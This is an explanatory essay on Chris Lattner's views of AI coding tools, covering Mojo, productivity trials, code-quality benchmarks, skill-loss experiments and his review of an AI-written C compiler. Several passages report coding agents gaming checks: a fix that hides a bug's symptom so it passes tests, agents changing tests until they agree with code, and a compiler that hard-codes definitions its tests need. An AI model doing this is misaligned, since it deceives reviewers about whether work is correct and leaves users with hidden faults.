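# Chris Lattner on how AI coding assistants will change programming and programmers

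## Who Lattner is and why he says programming languages still matter

Chris Lattner is a software engineer best known for LLVM, a set of building blocks for compilers. A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text that programmers write, into instructions a machine can run. Lattner began LLVM as a graduate student at the University of Illinois in 2000. LLVM spares language designers much of the work of writing a compiler, because each language needs only a front end that turns source code into a common intermediate form. LLVM then optimises that form and produces instructions for a particular processor. *Build to Last* (2025), Jeremy Howard's account of a conversation with Lattner, lists Rust, Swift and the C++ compiler Clang among the systems built on LLVM. Lattner started Clang at Apple, and from 2010 he also drove the creation of Swift, which Apple launched in 2014 and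 many programmers now use to write iPhone apps. *Chris Lattner*, the career record on his website, next lists a short spell running Tesla's Autopilot software and then a move to Google, where he co-founded MLIR, a newer compiler framework that also serves AI chips and other specialised hardware.

In January 2022 he co-founded Modular, a company that makes software for running AI models on chips from many manufacturers. In May 2023 Modular launched Mojo, a programming language with Python-like syntax that runs on AI chips as well as ordinary processors. The chipmaker Qualcomm completed its purchase of Modular on 29 July 2026 and made Lattner Executive Vice President of Advanced AI Software and Platforms (Qualcomm, 2026). He gives August as his start date in that job.

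Since 2023 people have kept asking Lattner whether programming languages have a future. They ask because of the spread of large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from vast amounts of text and code and produce either on request. An AI coding assistant is any tool that uses an LLM to write, explain, test or review code. Early assistants mostly completed lines that the programmer had begun. A coding agent works through a whole task by itself, editing files, running tests and trying again. If an agent can deliver a program that someone asked for in English, people may reasonably wonder why it matters what language the program is in.

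Lattner has a financial and reputational stake in whether programming languages still matter. For four and a half years he ran Modular, which wanted programmers to adopt its new language, Mojo, and Modular (2026) called Mojo the foundation for everything it does. Le Monde Informatique's *Qualcomm s'empare de Modular pour 3,9 Md$* put the value of the company's sale at $3.9 billion, and Qualcomm is keeping Mojo as a product. If Lattner had concluded that LLMs make languages irrelevant, he would have been arguing against his own company. His stake is a reason to look harder at the places where his argument turns into a recommendation of Mojo, but it doesn't refute the argument, which anyone can check step by step.

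### The 2023 argument

His fullest answer is a post on Modular's blog from about June 2023, dated by its mention of the unveiling of Mojo 0.1 "last month". Most of the post is written as "we", for the company, but one passage is in the first person singular and describes an early start in language design as a student. That fits Lattner, so the argument is very probably his own as well as his company's.

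Lattner's argument starts with the purpose of a programming language, which he thought of as a student as a way for a person to tell a computer what to do. In this sense a language is an abstraction, a simplified way of describing part of a system that lets people use it without knowing its details. For example, a programmer writes that two prices should be added, and the compiler decides where in the processor the numbers go. To tell a computer what to do, a program's text must have exactly one interpretation. It also helps if the text is short, which is why languages for experts, such as C++, keep adding shorter ways to write things they could already express.

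Working in teams changed his view. Interesting projects soon become too large for one person to keep track of, and programmers have to review their colleagues' code and build on libraries by people they have never met. They use the language to tell each other how the program behaves. People write most code once and read it many times, so ease of reading becomes more important than ease of writing. A clever notation that saves its author ten seconds can slow every later reader down by a minute.

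LLMs add a third direction, from computer to human. Lattner compared a code-generating tool to a new team member whose contributions the others must review. In 2023, these contributions were sometimes strikingly good but often subtly wrong, and some tools gave different answers to the same request. Whoever owns the product therefore has to find out what the generated code does, which for Lattner means reading it. So as LLMs spread, it becomes more important for a language to be easy to read and less important for it to be easy to write.

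Lattner gives the example of a mobile app that processes online purchases, and asks whether you would ship it without checking in the source code that it bills correctly. To extend his example, suppose the app sends a charge to the bank, the connection drops before the reply arrives, and the app tries again. If the first charge went through, the customer has now paid twice. The screen shows nothing wrong, and a quick trial over a good connection will never trigger the fault. An automatic test would catch it only if whoever wrote the tests had thought of dropped connections. But in readable source code, a reviewer who knows about payments can see a loop that repeats the charge without first checking whether the last one succeeded.

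The same example shows why Lattner had no interest in LLMs that skip source code and produce machine code directly. The double charge would still be there, but spread across many instructions that move numbers around inside the processor, which few people can or want to review.

How far this applies depends on the stakes. Lattner said it depends on what margin of error, and what cost, the code's owner will accept, and his more extreme example was software for sending people to the moon. The owner of a script that renames holiday photos might accept a large margin of error. He predicted that people would stay in the loop "for quite some time" for many applications, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

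He also made a stronger claim, that LLMs would not replace programming languages even if they became trustworthy. The argument from review cannot support this, because it depends on the models being unreliable and weakens as they improve. He added only that some uses will always need a human touch. The first purpose he gave for a language would have supported the claim better. Even if a perfectly reliable model is told to "refund late orders", someone still has to define "late" unambiguously. It is less clear that the definition must be written in a programming language, since a table of rules or a set of tests might do.

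By April 2026 he had a further reason for thinking that conventional code would survive. In the Refactoring Podcast's *Every Engineer Is a Manager Now* (2026), he described AI as "just another programming paradigm", comparable to object-oriented programming. He said it suits problems where computers meet human perception and the physical world, but that replacing all software with a model makes no sense because of cost, efficiency or delay. This seems right, but it applies to a more radical proposal, in which a model does the work itself and there is no program left to read. It doesn't help decide which language an agent should write in.

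### What makes a good language for LLMs, and whether Mojo is one

If ease of writing matters less, other qualities must decide between languages. Lattner and Modular proposed three in 2023:

- The language should be easy for people to read, and its implementation should scale to many kinds of software. Python is readable but too slow for some work. Languages that rely on certain kinds of automatic memory management fit badly with low-level systems and AI chips.
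- There should be plenty of existing code for LLMs to learn from. An LLM will do much better in Python, they wrote, than in a new language that has no code to train on.
- The language should have a rich ecosystem, meaning libraries, tools and a large community.

They then declared Mojo a perfect fit. In terms of training data, this was plainly wrong at the time, since Mojo was a month old and there was almost no Mojo code to train on. Modular planned to get around this by making Mojo a "fully compatible superset" of Python, so that valid Python would also be valid Mojo, and everything that models and programmers had learned about Python would carry over to Mojo.

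That plan has only partly succeeded. When Modular (2026) announced Mojo 1.0 on 11 August 2026, the language still lacked several features that Python programmers take for granted. Linuxiac's *Mojo 1.0 Programming Language Officially Released* lists pattern matching and a robust model for asynchronous programming (letting a program do other work while it waits) among those that were not ready for the release. Python has had both for years. Mojo 1.0 therefore looks like Python without being a superset of it, and a model that writes Mojo as if it were Python will sometimes produce code that the compiler rejects.

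Modular has addressed the shortage of examples by releasing Mojo's standard library as open source, followed by hundreds of thousands of lines of kernels, the small routines that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics chip (GPU). On the Refactoring Podcast, Lattner said these examples made it possible for Claude, Anthropic's LLM, to use Mojo. A programmer can give Claude a kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's established system for programming its GPUs, and ask for it in Mojo, "and Claude will just do it". Modular also publishes skill files, written instructions that an agent loads before a task. By the 1.0 release, these covered starting a project, programming GPUs and porting code from other languages. Mojo's website also provides its documentation as plain text, with an index for LLMs.

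In 2023 Lattner wrote as if a model could use only what it had absorbed in training. An agent in 2026 can also open the repository, read fifty similar kernels and imitate them. Lattner said in April that the tools can now handle even MLIR's obscure syntax this way. New languages are still at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than he supposed.

His evidence for Mojo is thinner. He said that an agent can often turn a Python program into Mojo that runs 700 times faster, and that moving to a GPU can bring another factor of a thousand. He named no programs and gave no success rate. Python is slow at the kind of arithmetic where such speedups occur, so a large gain over Python is little evidence of how Mojo compares with C++ or Rust. Porting is also an especially easy test, because the old program defines exactly what the new one should do. Lattner himself called the task verifiable and "a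 perfect use case for AI tools". He offered no evidence on whether agents write *new* software in Mojo as well as they do in Python.

On the other criteria the record is mixed. By Lattner's account, Modular's platform could run AI models on accelerators from six vendors by August 2026, which is real evidence that it scales across hardware. Scaling across kinds of software has yet to happen, and Modular itself describes making Mojo a truly great general-purpose systems language as the next phase. The community had to work with a closed compiler for four years, until Modular's *Mojo🔥 is now open source!* announced its release under a permissive licence on 18 August 2026. Version 1.0 came with a promise that later changes would mostly add to the language and seldom break existing programs. That stability probably matters for LLMs too, since a model trained on last year's Mojo is of limited use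 if the language has since changed.

Lattner took up the general question twice more in 2025. His website describes a segment of the July episode of the podcast Software Unscripted as his answer to a "FAQ" about why languages matter in a world of AI coding. In November he appeared on the Pragmatic Engineer podcast, and Metacast's *From Swift to Mojo and high-performance AI Engineering with Chris Lattner* (2025) lists a segment of about four minutes titled "A programming language for LLMs? No thanks". The title gives a verdict but no reasons. The verdict seems consistent with his earlier promotion of Mojo as ideal for LLMs, because the 2023 post had already defined the best language for an LLM as one that *people* find easy to read, and a language designed only for LLMs would not meet that definition.

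### Must people be able to read the code?

The 2023 argument depends on the inference that if someone must know what the code does, someone must be able to read it. Geoffrey Huntley, a software engineer who reports that he has not written code by hand for two years, rejects that inference. In *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable*, Huntley (2026) wrote that forty years of computing took a human reader, writer or operator for granted. He no longer thinks code should be readable, and wrote instead, "It needs to be explainable to a human."

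He demonstrates with a short function in Haskell, a language known for being difficult. He has deliberately obscured the function with one-letter names, and most programmers would struggle to understand it. He tells the reader to paste it into an LLM and ask for an explanation suitable for a child, using Python as a reference. According to the LLM's answer, the function sorts the letters of a word alphabetically. It reverses the word, then sweeps through it repeatedly, moving alphabetically earlier letters forward, until a sweep changes nothing. The answer also includes a Python version with helpful names and comments.

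Huntley agrees with Lattner that people need to understand their software, and rejects only the idea that this understanding must come from the code itself. He also still cares which programming languages he uses, and chooses ones that let him use cheaper models.

The explanation also comes from an LLM, so it can be subtly wrong in just the way Lattner feared. Huntley's own example contains a small mistake of this kind. One function in the Python version returns a true-or-false flag, named `moved` inside the function, and the comment says it reports whether anything moved. In fact, the flag is true when nothing has moved. The program still sorts correctly because the code that uses the flag treats it as meaning "done". Reading the Python reveals the mistake, but a programmer who trusted the comment would get the logic backwards.

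Lattner had already answered this position in 2023. He granted that LLMs can help explain complicated code but still preferred "a single, readable source of truth". The computer runs the Haskell, even if the explanation of it is wrong. For the purchasing app, a clear but wrong explanation of how it handles dropped connections would be worse than none. Huntley's approach is more attractive where errors do little harm, or where programmers can check the explanation independently, such as by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results.

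José Valim, the creator of the language Elixir, is more interested in those independent checks. In *Evolving programming languages in the AI era*, Valim (2026) agrees with Lattner that conveniences for the writer lose their value once agents do most of the writing. He also agrees that agents should not write assembly, the human-readable form of machine code, but for different reasons. A desktop application has to run on several kinds of processor, and nobody wants to maintain a separate assembly version for each. Avoiding that would mean inventing a common form and a translator for it, which would be a language and a compiler. Different languages also provide different guarantees, and he doubts that a single low-level language could provide them all. These reasons would hold even if LLMs never made a mistake and no person ever looked at the code, so they support Lattner's stronger claim better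 than his own argument does.

Valim differs from Lattner on what should make code trustworthy. Lattner relied on a person reading it. Valim wants languages to rely more on guarantees that a machine can check: types that make certain errors impossible to express, proofs, limits that the system enforces while the program runs, and extensive testing. Many modern languages let programmers leave out type declarations, because people find them tedious and the compiler can work them out. Tedium isn't a problem for agents, so Valim would have them write the declarations in full, which allows stricter checking and tells human readers more about what the code is meant to do.

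He also doubts that an established ecosystem will protect a language as well as Lattner assumed in 2023. Agents are good at porting libraries, so small communities may catch up with large ones, which would help Mojo. But Valim also sees an opposing effect: if an agent can build exactly the library a programmer needs, that programmer has less reason to help build a shared one, and this kind of shared work created the ecosystems in the first place.

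Valim's approach would remove much of the reviewer's work on the purchasing app. A type system can prevent code from adding dollars to euros, and a test can cut the connection a thousand times and count the charges. But someone still has to write down the rule that a customer should pay once per order, precisely enough for a machine to check, and someone who understands payments has to read it and agree that it is right.

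## Code quality and what programmers lose when they stop understanding code

In 2023 Lattner wanted people to be able to read the code that LLMs write, but two years later he was worried that many programmers had stopped trying to. He explained why on 5 October 2025, in a recorded conversation with Jeremy Howard, who teaches programming and AI through his organisation fast.ai. Howard has a stake in the subject, since his write-up in *Build to Last* opens with a notice for a course on mastering software while using AI and promotes Solveit, the coding environment his team is building. He told Lattner that his team had spent some months working through agents, and that "our productivity fell off a cliff".

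Lattner did not object to people treating programming as a means to an end. But he said that anyone whose code must survive for more than six months has a business reason to care how easily people can maintain and change it.

### How much time the tools save

Lattner said that AI made him 10 to 20% more productive, and described what he got from it as "some really fancy code completion and autocomplete". He liked having it write boilerplate, the repetitive code that many programs need. It also saved him from memorising APIs, the commands through which a program uses a library, and was "amazing" for learning an unfamiliar codebase. In the full recording of *Build to Last*, he also said he thought the gain for prototypes was probably five- or tenfold. He wished for an objective measurement, and guessed it would show that AI is transformative for one group, people who build prototypes or can't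 program at all, and much less so for another, people who maintain production code.

A randomised trial had already studied developers similar to his second group. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had typically contributed to them for five years. They supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

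The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Lattner's figure is also a self-assessment by an expert who works mostly on large codebases. The developers in the trial felt a similar benefit even though AI was slowing them down, so his estimate is weak evidence that it saved him time. Becker and colleagues found likely reasons for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was worse on tasks they knew well. The results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, which is where Lattner said AI helped him most.

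METR's second trial began in August 2025 and covers the weeks around the conversation. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data, run from a substantial time saving to a 9% increase in task time.

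METR itself considers these figures unreliable, because between 30% and 50% of the developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty by hand. Since the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most, the real savings were probably larger. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The gap is in the direction Lattner guessed, but much smaller than he described.

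An estimate of 10 to 20% was a reasonable guess for an expert in the autumn of 2025, but it is now badly out of date. Agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In June 2026 Anthropic relayed a report from the payments company Stripe that Claude Fable 5 had completed a migration across a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic sells the model, and migrations suit agents unusually well because they tend to repeat similar edits. Even so, this was not autocomplete and the code was not a prototype, so Lattner's remarks on those two points describe only October 2025. He half expected this, since he told Howard that the tools would get "way better".

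### The bug fix that should not have been merged

Lattner's main example of what goes wrong involved a senior engineer who handed a reported bug to an agent without first working out the cause. The agent wrote a fix, which became a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code. The fix removed the symptom, but the new code was in the wrong place and did the wrong thing. Lattner said that merging it would have replaced one bug with several that were harder to understand.

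He gave no technical details, but a fix like this could go wrong in the purchasing app from his 2023 post. Suppose customers complain that they see two charges for one order, and an agent changes the order-history screen to hide the duplicate. The complaint seems resolved, and a test that counts the charges on the screen will pass. But the bank is still taking the money twice, and the screen now hides the evidence from the next programmer who investigates. A reviewer who knows how the app handles payments would ask why the agent had changed the screen.

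Nobody at Modular merged the change. Lattner credited the engineer, who was experienced enough not to merge something just because it passed its tests, and the company's practice of code review. He was more worried about the habit of not trying to understand the problem and hoping that the agent would. Review works only if the reviewers know how the system fits together, and they learn much of that by tracing bugs to their causes. If a team hands this work to agents, its reviewers will gradually become worse at spotting a fix in the wrong place.

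This one anecdote doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes. The FrontierCode benchmark gives a better idea. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, launched it in June 2026. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argued that models had already shown they could write correct code, and that the question was now whether they could write *good* code. They therefore asked whether a project's maintainer would merge the result. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent receives a real open-source project with one issue to fix, and works on it alone. The grading uses tests that the agent hasn't seen and criteria from a maintainer. These cover whether the change behaves correctly, breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions.

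The current version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), appeared on 27 October with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Four other models fell from 47–50% on the earlier version to 24–29%. In November, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best result in the company's comparison.

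A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and the others earn partial or full marks. Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% therefore means that at least 49% of its solutions passed the blocking criteria. The true share could be a good deal higher, so the score isn't the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Everyday bugs are also easier than these tasks. Still, up to half of the best model's solutions may have had a fault that the maintainers considered disqualifying. Cognition wrote that models struggle to work out what the user intends, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term consequences of a change. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has little reason to exaggerate these faults. Later evidence supports Lattner's example much better than it supports his productivity estimate.

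### Tests and lines of code

If review is slow and fallible, programmers may naturally have the AI write more tests. Lattner agreed that AI is very good at writing unit tests, which are small automatic checks on one part of a program, but warned that they can become technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes slower or riskier. A test may check some detail of how the code works but not whether the code does what it is meant to do. The risk is greater when tests use mocks, which stand in for parts of the system such as a bank.

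Suppose a test of the purchasing app uses a fake bank and checks that the app opens a connection, sends the charge and writes a log entry, in that order. If a programmer changes the code to write the log entry first, the test fails even though the app still charges customers correctly. But the test would still pass if the app charged people twice after a dropped connection, because the fake bank never drops one. A few hundred tests like this slow down design changes and do little to protect customers.

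Agents have weakened part of this argument, since they can easily rewrite hundreds of tests. But if an agent changes both the code and the tests until they agree, the tests are no longer an independent check. Somebody still has to decide which failures matter. The extensive testing that Valim wants would need the same care.

Lattner also wanted tests to run in less than a minute, ideally less than 30 seconds, because programmers repeatedly edit, compile and test their code. Modular's full test suite can't run that fast, so programmers need to be able to test one component alone. LLVM allows this by providing small tools that run only one component, such as the parser or the optimiser. He was thinking of people, but slow tests delay agents too. An agent that needs twenty attempts spends ten minutes on testing if each run takes 30 seconds, and more than three hours if each takes ten minutes.

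Lattner dismissed the number of lines written by AI as "a completely useless metric" and called verbose, repetitive code a liability. The first METR trial supports him. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, yet they took longer to finish. A manager who counted lines would have wrongly reported a large gain in productivity. Becker and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra code contributed to the delay, and some of it may have been useful.

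### What happens to the programmer

Vibe coding means accepting AI-written code without trying to understand it. Howard compared it to a gambling machine, where you keep pulling the lever hoping the next attempt will work, and Lattner agreed. Lattner, who later became more optimistic about junior engineers, was then especially concerned about people just out of university. Many were anxious about finding a job and had decided to vibe-code everything because it looked productive. He thought this could stop them from developing as engineers at all. He advised aiming for mastery, because anyone can use the same tools and an engineer needs some way to stand out.

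The best test of this claim is an experiment from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in a different result. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

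The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those without. They finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test the skill that a reviewer needs to catch a bad fix. The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
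|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on the AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

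These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so curiosity may explain why some learned more. But the pattern fits Lattner's distinction between looking something up to learn how it works and looking it up to avoid thinking about it. The engineers who only asked about concepts ran into many errors and fixed them on their own, yet they were still faster than every group except the one that had the AI write everything.

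The quiz came straight after the task, so the experiment can't show whether the loss lasts. A second experiment, reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), followed students for longer. The 29 students with AI scored 89% on a set of coding tasks, against 69% for the 26 without it. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 85% of the other group. At a later check, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, against 4% of the other group. Recall is a crude measure, since professionals often forget individual lines and can look them up. But the results suggest that many students in the AI group had barely read the code they handed in.

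Lattner claimed that people who don't understand code will struggle to develop it further. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested this with 59 computer science students, some using a coding agent and others a chatbot. The students with agents were more productive at first but understood less, which made their code harder for them to extend. They needed fewer prompts than the chatbot users in the first task (5.8 against 11.6), but more when they had to extend the program (6.8 against 4.7). Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to what Lattner feared for teams, although a student exercise is much smaller than a product that many people maintain for years.

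Howard predicted "a bifurcation of skills", in which people who use AI to learn pull ahead of people who use it to avoid learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) offers some support for this among competitive programmers. It tracked 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025, looking for signs of AI use such as more solutions that were right first time and fewer quick debugging retries. Among users who started in the AI era and went on to the ICPC, a university programming contest that bans AI, those whose practice had shifted further towards these signs tended to do better in the contest. Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which filter out people who let AI replace their practice, leaving those who used it to practise better. The signs are imperfect, since a programmer who is simply improving will also get more solutions right first time.

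### Planning around AGI

Some programmers see little point in learning to debug if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, is about to arrive. Lattner answered that progress in AI looks like several S-curves piled on top of one another, each of which starts slowly, rises steeply and then flattens. For example, he said, progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, had looked exponential and then levelled off. He had not yet seen the "spark" of AGI.

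The S-curve argument doesn't establish when progress will slow, because overall progress can continue as long as new S-curves begin. In coding, no slowdown came in the following year.

He also described his own mistake at Tesla in 2017, when he was convinced that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2020. His job was to get a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York, and he told Howard that he had failed. The talk about programming reminded him of 2017, with the same trillions of dollars at stake and the same predictions about jobs.

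The story is a good reason to distrust confident insiders, including Lattner himself, but it is a poor guide to how fast coding agents will improve. A self-driving car has to handle a rare event correctly the first time, with people inside. A coding agent can fail nine times in a test environment and submit its tenth attempt, which a reviewer can still reject. Agents can therefore be useful to companies long before they are reliable.

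Lattner didn't claim to know when AGI would come. "Maybe it is tomorrow," he said. But he warned that programmers who stop learning while they wait may lose years of their own development. That is sensible advice under uncertainty, but he left out the opposite risk, that someone could spend those years mastering a skill that agents soon perform for almost nothing. This risk is greatest for work he was already glad to hand over, such as writing boilerplate and memorising APIs, and smaller for working out why a program fails and whether an agent has put a proposed fix in the right place.

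## What an AI-written compiler showed about implementation and invention

In October 2025 Lattner described his AI tools as fancy autocomplete. Four months later Anthropic released the Claude C Compiler (CCC), which a team of Claude agents had written with little human help. Lattner was well placed to judge it because he had started Clang, one of the two most widely used open-source C compilers. He concluded that AI could now do much of the work of building a large system, but that people still had to invent the new ideas for such systems.

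### How the agents wrote it

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the project to find out what LLMs could barely do. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published on 5 February 2026, he describes asking a team of 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch in the programming language Rust. The compiler had to be able to compile the kernel (the core) of Linux.

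Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in an endless loop. When it finished a task, it merged its changes into the shared version, and a new session began with no memory of the last. To claim a task, an agent saved a text file naming it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose another. No agent was in charge, and each usually took the "next most obvious" problem. Carlini gave a few agents standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code, writing documentation and criticising the design.

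Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. The method stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. To solve this, Carlini compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, the other widely used open-source C compiler, and the rest with CCC. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to be in the files CCC had compiled, and recompiling some of those with GCC narrowed it down. Each agent could then work on a different bug, and the agents could compare their work with a compiler that already did the job correctly.

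After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had written about 100,000 lines of Rust. According to Carlini, CCC could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as the database Postgres and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

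Carlini reported several failures. An ordinary PC needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start Linux. CCC's version was more than 60 kilobytes, over Linux's limit of 32, so CCC uses GCC for that part. CCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Even with every optimisation on, CCC produced less efficient programs than GCC did with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked.

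An independent comparison, *CCC vs GCC* (2026), found much the same. CCC compiled every C file in the Linux kernel, but the build failed when the compiled files were being linked together, because some of the information the linker needed was wrong. CCC compiled the database SQLite correctly, but that version ran between 737 and 158,000 times slower than GCC's, mainly because it kept moving values to memory when they could have stayed in the processor's much faster registers.

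### Lattner's review

Lattner published his review, *The Claude C Compiler*, on Modular's blog on 18 February 2026. He called CCC "real progress, a milestone for the industry", though not a revolution. Earlier tools had been good at local tasks, such as writing a function, but the agents that built CCC had kept the parts of a large system consistent with one another while correcting it over many rounds of testing.

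He also thought compilers suit AI unusually well. A compiler splits the source code into words and symbols, arranges them in a tree that shows the grammar, translates the tree into an intermediate representation (the common form on which LLVM is built), optimizes it, and produces instructions for a processor. Each of these stages has a defined input and output, and compiler engineers have used similar names and structures for decades. The feedback is also clear, because a compiled program either behaves correctly or doesn't.

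*Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (Shape of Code, 2026), by a veteran compiler writer, includes a rough calculation that helps explain why stages and feedback matter. CCC has 351 source files. If an LLM had a 90% chance of getting each file right, its chance of getting them all right in one attempt would be less than one in a quadrillion. But it would have about a 31% chance of getting a group of 11 files right, so 13 attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one success. It could therefore build the compiler group by group, as long as tests showed which attempt had worked. The real agents mostly repaired files instead of starting again, but they depended on tests in the same way.

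In the repository, Lattner found a classic design that the agents had laid out in the first major commit, with "pretty amazing" design documents for the major subsystems. Much of it looked familiar to him from LLVM. Like LLVM, CCC has an intermediate representation with an instruction called GetElementPtr, which calculates where an item sits inside a larger piece of data. Both divide programs into blocks that each end with a "terminator", an instruction that determines which block runs next. Both also have a step called Mem2Reg, which replaces variables stored in memory with values that a processor can keep in registers.

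Lattner thought CCC resembled "a competent textbook implementation", the kind a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. John Regehr (2026), whose research group makes widely used tools for testing compilers, rated it slightly above a course project but far below production compilers such as GCC and Clang.

Lattner found the mistakes more revealing than the successes. His list, which skybrian (2026), in *The Claude C compiler*, copied out when sharing the review on the discussion site Tildes, has three items:

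- The code generator, which produces the processor's instructions, is a "toy" and poorly organised. The optimiser reads the finished assembly text back in and tries to improve that, when it should be working on the intermediate representation.
- The parser, which works out the grammar, seems to recover badly from errors in the source code and to get some unusual cases wrong.
- CCC doesn't seem to read system headers, and has the definitions that its tests need written into it.

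He considered the last of these the big problem, because it suggested that CCC wouldn't work well on programs outside its test suite.

### Programs outside the tests

A header is a file that lists the functions and data types that a library or operating system provides, and almost every C program begins by including a few. Lattner noted that system headers are much messier than ordinary code, so reading them properly is hard. An agent can avoid this work by building in only the definitions that the tests use. The tests will then pass even though the compiler can't read headers, and the problem will appear only when somebody compiles a program that needs a definition the agent didn't include.

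Shape of Code found another gap of this kind. A C compiler has to reject certain programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice in the same place or does arithmetic on a structure (a bundle of values such as a customer's name and address). CCC accepted many such programs. The blogger's explanation was that LLMs are trained on published source code, nearly all of which compiles, so their training data contains few of the errors a compiler should catch. Tests that use only valid programs won't reveal this gap. He also found code for one standard optimisation that, in the few cases he tried, had no effect on the compiler's output. A test that checks only whether the compiled program gives the right answer would not detect this either.

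Regehr looked for a more dangerous fault, in which CCC accepts a valid program but silently produces code that does the wrong thing. His group's tools, Csmith and YARPGen, generate random C programs to expose such errors. In an earlier trial by someone else, CCC had miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. One of the bugs Regehr found was in division. CCC's fast division method works only for numbers up to about 2.1 billion, but CCC also used it for many values of a type that can hold numbers up to 4.3 billion. A program that divided three billion by a constant could therefore get a wrong answer without warning, and a test suite that never divided such a large number would not reveal the bug.

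Regehr's next experiment counts against Lattner's pessimism. He ran YARPGen, reduced each failure to a few lines of C, and passed these to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with no guidance except GCC and LLVM as references. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 more YARPGen programs produced no miscompilation. He then switched to Csmith, and another 200,000 programs produced none either. Every fix had come from a YARPGen failure, yet the fixes also seem to have removed the faults that Csmith had exposed. That would be very surprising if the agents had merely fitted the compiler to its tests. Regehr concluded that CCC was not "irrevocably specialized" for the tests used to develop it, though he said it could easily have been.

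The two tools generate only part of C, so Regehr's tests did not cover the headers or the missing error messages. He also did not check whether the fixes were well designed, writing, "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." But for the part of C he tested, a few small repairs were enough, and the basic design was sound.

### Copying and licences

Some programmers dismissed CCC as a copy of existing compilers with extra bugs. One reported about 30 unusual cases in which it behaves just like chibicc, a small open-source C compiler. Carlini had called the project a "clean-room implementation", which normally means writing a new version of a program without seeing the original's source code. His agents had no internet access, but Claude had very probably learned from GCC and LLVM in training. The Shape of Code blogger also suspected copying at first, because the code was so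 well organised. He searched for some of its comments and found no matches, which makes wholesale word-for-word copying less likely but doesn't rule out translation from another language.

Lattner thought that Claude had translated "large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust, but he still found the criticism ridiculous: "I certainly learned from GCC when building Clang!" This is a good answer to the objection that CCC's design is unoriginal, since compiler writers have always borrowed designs, but a weaker one to the objection about translation. Studying GCC and then writing a different compiler is not the same as converting GCC's code line by line, and a copyright licence may well treat the two differently.

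Lattner also asked where, legally, learning ends and copying begins, and didn't claim to know. He acknowledged that some of CCC's standard headers and utility code closely resembled existing files. He wrote that people also learn by studying other people's systems, but that the scale and automation are new. He expected AI to make proprietary software cheap to rebuild, so that companies would be protected less by owning a codebase and more by execution, continued innovation and the community around their products. He thought the law would have to adapt, as it did to Linux and open-source software, and he bet on open collaboration. Modular's release of the Mojo compiler as open source six months later is consistent with that view.

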